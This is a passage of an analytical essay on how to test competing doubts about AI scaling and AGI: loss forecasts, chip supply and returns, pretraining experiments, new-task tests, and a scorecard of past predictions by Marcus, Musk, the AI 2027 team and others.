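| the law | The largest runs end with higher losses than the developer forecast from smaller runs of the same recipe | Scarce or costly compute makes runs smaller, but smaller runs should still match the forecast | Developers, or auditors who can see their records |
| supply | Losses match the forecast, but compute or data grows more slowly while its price rises | If buyers had lost interest, prices would fall | Epoch AI, chip makers, electricity companies |
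| returns | Losses match the forecast and chips are easy to get, but each new level of ability costs more than customers will pay for it | If chips were scarce, developers would compete for them | Developers' accountants, investors |
| pretraining | Models with more pretraining do no better than others with the same later training and inference compute | Someone who doubts only sufficiency expects more pretraining to keep helping on familiar tasks | Developers |
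| abilities | Losses match the forecast, but abilities that the developer publicly predicted do not appear | If the law had failed, the losses would be too high | Developers, with outside testers |
| sufficiency | Scores rise on familiar kinds of task, but models learn unfamiliar ones no faster | If lower loss brought no abilities, familiar tasks would stall too | Independent testers, employers |
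| the AGI concept (in part) | Weak areas do not catch up as models improve, and training in one skill does not help others | Someone who doubts only sufficiency can expect a better method to produce all-round ability | Developers, testers |
| impact | AI matches staff in trials of most kinds of work, but output per hour grows no faster for years | If AI lacked the abilities, it would fail the trials | Employers, statistical offices |

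### Loss, prices and pretraining

Developers already forecast a large model's loss from smaller runs, so they could test the power law publicly just by giving the forecast to an outside auditor before training starts. In the earlier worked example, a break that halved both exponents raised the loss from 1.75 to 1.78. If the developer's forecasts usually missed by about 0.005, a miss of 0.03 would be six times the normal error. A software fault could also cause one such miss, so the next run would have to show a similar one. The auditor could publish the size of each miss without revealing the training recipe.

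Doubts about supply and doubts about returns are harder to tell apart, because either a chip shortage or poor returns could slow the growth of compute. Chip prices help, since a shortage raises them and weak demand lowers them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, and estimates that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. So far the constraint looks more like supply than returns. But companies also buy chips to serve existing customers, so a shortage does not show that training a larger model would be profitable.

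A direct test of returns would compare the cost of an improvement with the revenue it brings in. In an example from an older report by CSET, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, raising a computing budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted the share of AI-written programs that passed their tests from about 65% to 75%, at a cost of about $9 million per percentage point. Epoch AI expects the largest models of 2030 to need investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue would reach $540 billion after three years if its revenue tripled every year. If its revenue only doubled each year, it would reach $160 billion, and investing hundreds of billions would be much harder to justify.

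For pretraining, a developer would need to vary one kind of compute at a time. The table shows invented scores for models that all write answers of the same length.

| Pretraining compute | Ordinary reinforcement learning | Ten times as much reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 50 | 60 |
| Ten times as much, if the doubt is right | 51 | 61 |
| Ten times as much, if the doubt is wrong | 55 | 75 |

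In the last row, extra pretraining adds only 5 points with the ordinary amount of reinforcement learning but 15 with more. A developer who tested only the first column could give up on pretraining too early. The larger runs would also need enough fresh text, or a shortage of data might look like a failure of pretraining. Universities could run this experiment with small models, but the doubt is about the largest ones, and only a few companies could afford to run it at that scale.

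### RAND's test and learning speed

In a report for RAND, Sarma and colleagues propose a test of whether present methods are sufficient for AGI. They would take models from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, at least ten times as much as the runs they describe as current, and test them on genuinely new tasks. These would include tasks that require working out causes or solving long problems with many steps. They argue that better benchmark scores would not settle the question, because both sides expect them. Robust gains on the new tasks would support the believers in scaling. If performance levelled off or stayed brittle despite the extra compute, that would strengthen the sceptics' case.

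If training costs keep rising at their past rate, the largest run will cost $10 billion around 2029 or 2030. It could happen sooner, since $10 billion is only a quarter of what Anthropic now spends on compute and infrastructure in a year. But developers will change their methods before then, so testers would again need models of several sizes trained with the same methods.

It is also hard to know which tasks are new to a model, because outsiders can't search the leading companies' training data. A puzzle that its author thinks is original may have thousands of near-copies in that data. Sarma and colleagues admit that distinguishing real generalisation from skilful interpolation between known examples is an unsolved problem.

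Counting only models' first attempts at a test would help, because developers could not have prepared for it. On each version of ARC-AGI, leading models' early scores were about 5% or less, and later models did far better. The low early scores are weak evidence for the sceptical view that models still fail whenever the format changes, because the designers of each new version looked for tasks that were hard for existing models. A fairer test would use tasks chosen without looking at models' results, such as a random sample of procedures that trainees at many companies had learned in the past month.

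Testers could also measure how many examples models need to learn a procedure. Suppose a model needs 1,000 examples where a human trainee needs three, and the model's number falls as a power law of compute. If ten times the compute cuts it to 300, the model will match the trainee after about five tenfold increases. If ten times the compute cuts it only to 800, matching the trainee will take 26 tenfold increases, which no developer could ever supply. The starting gap is the same in both cases, so testers need the rate of improvement to judge whether scaling could be enough. Researchers could estimate that rate from models of a few sizes without waiting for a $10 billion run.

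Progress in software can be a misleading guide to how general AI progress is. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains that a model can write its own tests for a large programming job and then spend a long time improving its program against them. Testers could measure how much progress depends on this kind of checking by pairing tasks that take people equally long but differ in how easily a program can check the answer. If the performance gap between the two tasks in each pair stayed the same as models grew, sceptics could fairly object to forecasts based on coding.

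Unpublished work is another source of unfamiliar tasks. Buntz (2026) reports in *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* that agents with a $3,000 budget failed to satisfy the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. They included GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Fable 5.2, the two highest scorers on its Capabilities Index. This is one employer's judgement, but it is good evidence that the highest-scoring models are still some way below a competent employee.

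### What results can settle about AGI and its impact

No ability result alone can settle the doubt about the AGI concept, because people first have to agree on what counts as AGI. A model that scored 100% under *A Definition of AGI* would be AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, but someone who requires a robot body or expert-level science could accept the score and still deny that the model is AGI. Sarma and colleagues also warn against using thresholds as automatic triggers for policy, partly because people argue about what a threshold means once a system has crossed it.

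But the doubt includes some empirical claims, such as that AI's abilities will stay uneven, so no single level will describe them. Sarma and colleagues point out that a system that beats people in 80% of areas may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains. Testers can check whether the weakest areas catch up as the average rises. On Hendrycks's scoring, long-term memory did not catch up between GPT-4 and GPT-5. If the weak areas did catch up, and training in one skill also improved others, the idea of general ability would become more useful, though where to draw the line would still be arbitrary.

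Economists can't properly test the doubt about impact until AI has the necessary abilities. If AI can't yet do an employee's job, a lack of economic growth isn't evidence that adoption is slow. Once AI passes trials in real workplaces, economists could measure the delay before output per hour rises. They would have to measure output directly instead of relying on workers' estimates. In a randomised trial by METR in 2025, which Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed that the tools had made them 20% faster.

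Even accurate figures may be ambiguous for several years. Economists describe a "productivity J-curve", in which companies first spend time and money reorganising around a new technology and only later see the gains. People who believe in this pattern expect a few years of flat productivity, but so do people who think AI will never matter much, so Sarma and colleagues think this dispute may be difficult to resolve gradually.

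### What opponents agree on

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI research being automated within a few years, followed by a rapid rise to superintelligence. The *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, have made the most serious public attempt to find a test that would separate their views. In July 2025, some of them spent two days at a workshop hosted by CSET looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised to find none. That November, Narayanan, Kapoor and three members of the *AI 2027* team published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with the researcher Nicholas Carlini, who wrote the first draft.

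Both sides thought that by 2027 or 2028, AI could beat experts on every benchmark that leading developers were then reporting, and possibly on ARC-AGI-3 too. They also agreed that at the end of 2029, AI might still be unable to reliably book a flight on an ordinary website. So neither Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 nor repeated failures to book flights should change either side's mind.

Their disagreement is mostly about what happens later. The *AI 2027* team think developers will fix such basic failures within ten years, and plausibly within five. Their median dates for "strong AGI", which can learn and work independently at least as well as the best people, were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. They had already explained in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a middle ground between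 the two views is hard to find.

One expectation that both sides shared may already be wrong. They thought AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but less than a year after they made that prediction, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Whether this counts as independent scientific discovery depends on whether mathematics is a science and how much people helped.

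Narayanan and Kapoor say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. According to a commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. The assistant is the better test for outsiders because anyone could try it, whereas self-improvement would begin inside a company.

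*When AI Builds AI* (Newman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), CSET's report on the workshop, offers less hope of a decisive test. Jang, in *Underdetermination at the frontier*, quotes one of its main findings, that evidence will probably not show in advance whether automating AI research leads to an explosion or a plateau. One reason is that a company might need to automate more research each year just to keep progress at its present pace. To separate the two views, the company would have to publish how fast its models improved relative to the compute and staff it used. The joint statement reports work in progress on measures that would tell its two futures apart.

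### The record of past predictions

Gary Marcus has graded his own predictions more often than most people in this debate. In *Review of past predictions*, he judged his seven main predictions for 2024 to be "pretty much right on the money" and made 25 more for 2025. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he said he had got 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions right. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the *AI 2027* team, which believes in rapid progress, compared its own scenario with events. *2025 in AI predictions* scores many people's claims, including Elon Musk's forecast.

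| Forecaster | Prediction | Doubt it tested | Result by November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marcus, 2022 | Some important tasks, such as understanding implied meaning, might not improve with scale | Abilities | Wrong about that task |
| Marcus, 2022 | Data or compute might run out | Supply | Not so far |
| Marcus, 2024 | No GPT-5 or other massive advance in 2024 | Pretraining | Right about GPT-5, otherwise disputed |
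| Musk, 2024 | AI smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025 | Sufficiency | Mostly false |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | AGI by 2027 is strikingly plausible | Supply and sufficiency | Undecided |
| Marcus, 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | Sufficiency | Right on most definitions |
| Marcus, 2025 | Leading AI companies' valuations could start to fall in 2025 | Returns | Wrong for OpenAI |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | Returns | About $20 billion |
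| *AI 2027*, 2025 | AI substantially speeds up AI research by the end of 2025 | Returns to research | Behind schedule |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Sufficiency | Undecided |
| Marcus, for 2026 | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Sufficiency | Undecided |

A correct prediction is weak evidence if opponents expected the same thing. Suppose a sceptic was 99% sure that AGI would not arrive in 2025, and a believer who expected it around 2030 was 95% sure. When 2025 ended without AGI, the odds should have moved towards the sceptic by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Marcus's prediction that AGI would not arrive in 2025 was therefore a good test of Musk's view but hardly tested *AI 2027*. Several of his other high-confidence predictions, such as continued copyright lawsuits and weak American regulation, had nothing to do with scaling. His prediction that hallucinations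 would continue was relevant, but he didn't say what rate would prove him wrong.

Whether Marcus's prediction for 2024 came true depends on how one counts reasoning models. He deserves credit for predicting that OpenAI would not release GPT-5 that year, when many people expected it. But OpenAI did release o1 and announce o3, which he acknowledged as a possible exception. If those models were a massive advance, he was wrong to expect a year without one, though still right to doubt pretraining.

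Marcus's predictions about electricity and valuations were less successful than those about methods. In 2022 he cited a draft paper he was co-writing, which estimated the electricity needed to master Big-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, by scaling up. The estimate was over a quarter of American consumption, or the output of more than 100 large nuclear reactors for a year. By 2025 leading models had nearly mastered the collection's hardest tasks with far less electricity. Marcus also suggested that valuations could fall in 2025, but OpenAI's rose from $300 billion to $500 billion between April and October. *AI 2027*, however, had expected it to reach $500 billion by June.

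Believers in fast progress have predicted inputs and revenue better than dates for AGI. The *AI 2027* team found that compute had grown mostly as expected, but that AI had sped up research less than expected, mainly because the team had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025. By the time of the joint statement, all three *AI 2027* authors involved in it had moved their median dates for strong AGI back by two to four years. Musk has moved his date too, and *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists his current forecast for AGI as the end of 2026. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* made Anthropic's prediction testable and gave it about a 6% chance.

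AI employees also failed to arrive when expected. Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes an OpenAI agent that spent 14 minutes trying to pick an item from a drop-down menu. That failure fits doubts about sufficiency better than doubts about impact, because the agent was limited by its ability rather than by slow adoption.

Forecasters have more often underestimated progress on benchmarks than overestimated it. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment by Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, who collected forecasts of test scores from 2021 to 2023. Both AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition problems. The AI experts improved in the second year, but the superforecasters still forecast scores that were too low. The Forecasting Research Institute likewise concluded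 in 2026 that its median expert was substantially underestimating benchmark progress. These errors are evidence against doubts about abilities, at least as benchmarks measure them, but not against doubts about sufficiency, since both sides of that dispute expect scores to rise.

Progress on longer tasks has surprised people too. A January 2026 forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence put METR's 50% time horizon at 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, the blog post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* said this already looked too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, though it solved only four of them reliably. The same forecaster's prediction for the Epoch Capabilities Index was much closer, at 169 for the end of the year, and the best score in September was 167. A forecaster can therefore predict the index well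 and still misjudge what a model with that score can do.

Judging a prediction can be difficult even when the forecaster named the ability in advance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored ten such predictions early, including one that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. That prediction seemed clearly wrong after a run of new AI proofs, but the details turned out to be ambiguous.

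Marcus and Brundage avoided some of this trouble by appointing judges for their bet on the ten achievements. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. At those stakes, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. A result of seven would win Marcus the bet, but people could still disagree about what it showed.

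### If gains halved next year

Suppose the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has been rising by about 15 points a year, rises by only 7.5 next year. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, that the index gains 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7, can be written as

yearly gain ≈ 6.5 × ln(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

A gain of 15 points a year corresponds to tenfold annual growth in the combined effect of algorithms and physical compute, and a gain of 7.5 points to about 3.2-fold growth. If better algorithms contribute a factor of three, physical compute contributes the other 3.3. If algorithms kept improving at that rate, growth in compute would have to stop almost completely to halve the gain. If compute doubled each year, the index would still rise by about 11.6 points. A moderate chip shortage would therefore not be enough to halve the gain.

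Observers would have to check whether progress had really slowed before choosing among the doubts. If three new models a year each add five points to the index, delaying one release from December to January cuts that year's gain by a third. The index may also stop rising when leading models answer nearly every question, in which case harder tests might still show the usual gain.

Companies could also slow down on purpose. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. If companies were holding back finished models, inspectors could find them by testing the best internal models as well as the released ones.

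If the slowdown was real, compute would be the next thing to check. If the compute used in the largest training runs had barely grown, rising chip prices would point to a shortage, while falling prices and idle data centres would point to poor returns. If compute had grown as usual, neither a shortage nor poor returns would explain the slowdown, and the most useful evidence would be the developers' loss forecasts. Losses well above those forecasts would suggest a break in the power law.

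If the losses matched the forecasts, the problem would be in turning lower loss into ability, or in the training that follows. The experiment with different amounts of pretraining and reinforcement learning would help locate it. If extra reinforcement learning raised scores but extra pretraining no longer did, the result would be consistent with the doubt about pretraining. The opposite result would mean that reinforcement learning had reached a limit, giving developers a reason to return to larger pretraining runs. If neither helped on familiar tasks, the doubt about abilities would be the strongest.

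A halving of the index's growth rate would be much weaker evidence about whether scaling is sufficient. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, METR's time horizon doubles with every five points on the index, so the length of task that models can complete would still grow 2.8-fold a year, instead of eightfold. Starting from 16 hours, models would reach tasks that take a person a working month in a little over two years instead of about one. A believer in scaling could accept that delay, so a sceptic would need evidence that models were still learning unfamiliar work no faster than before. That evidence would be just as damaging if the index kept rising by 15 points a year.

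The slowdown would make the doubt about impact easier to test. While abilities changed slowly, economists could see how much output rose because more companies had learned to use the technology. The slowdown wouldn't help settle whether AGI is a good concept.
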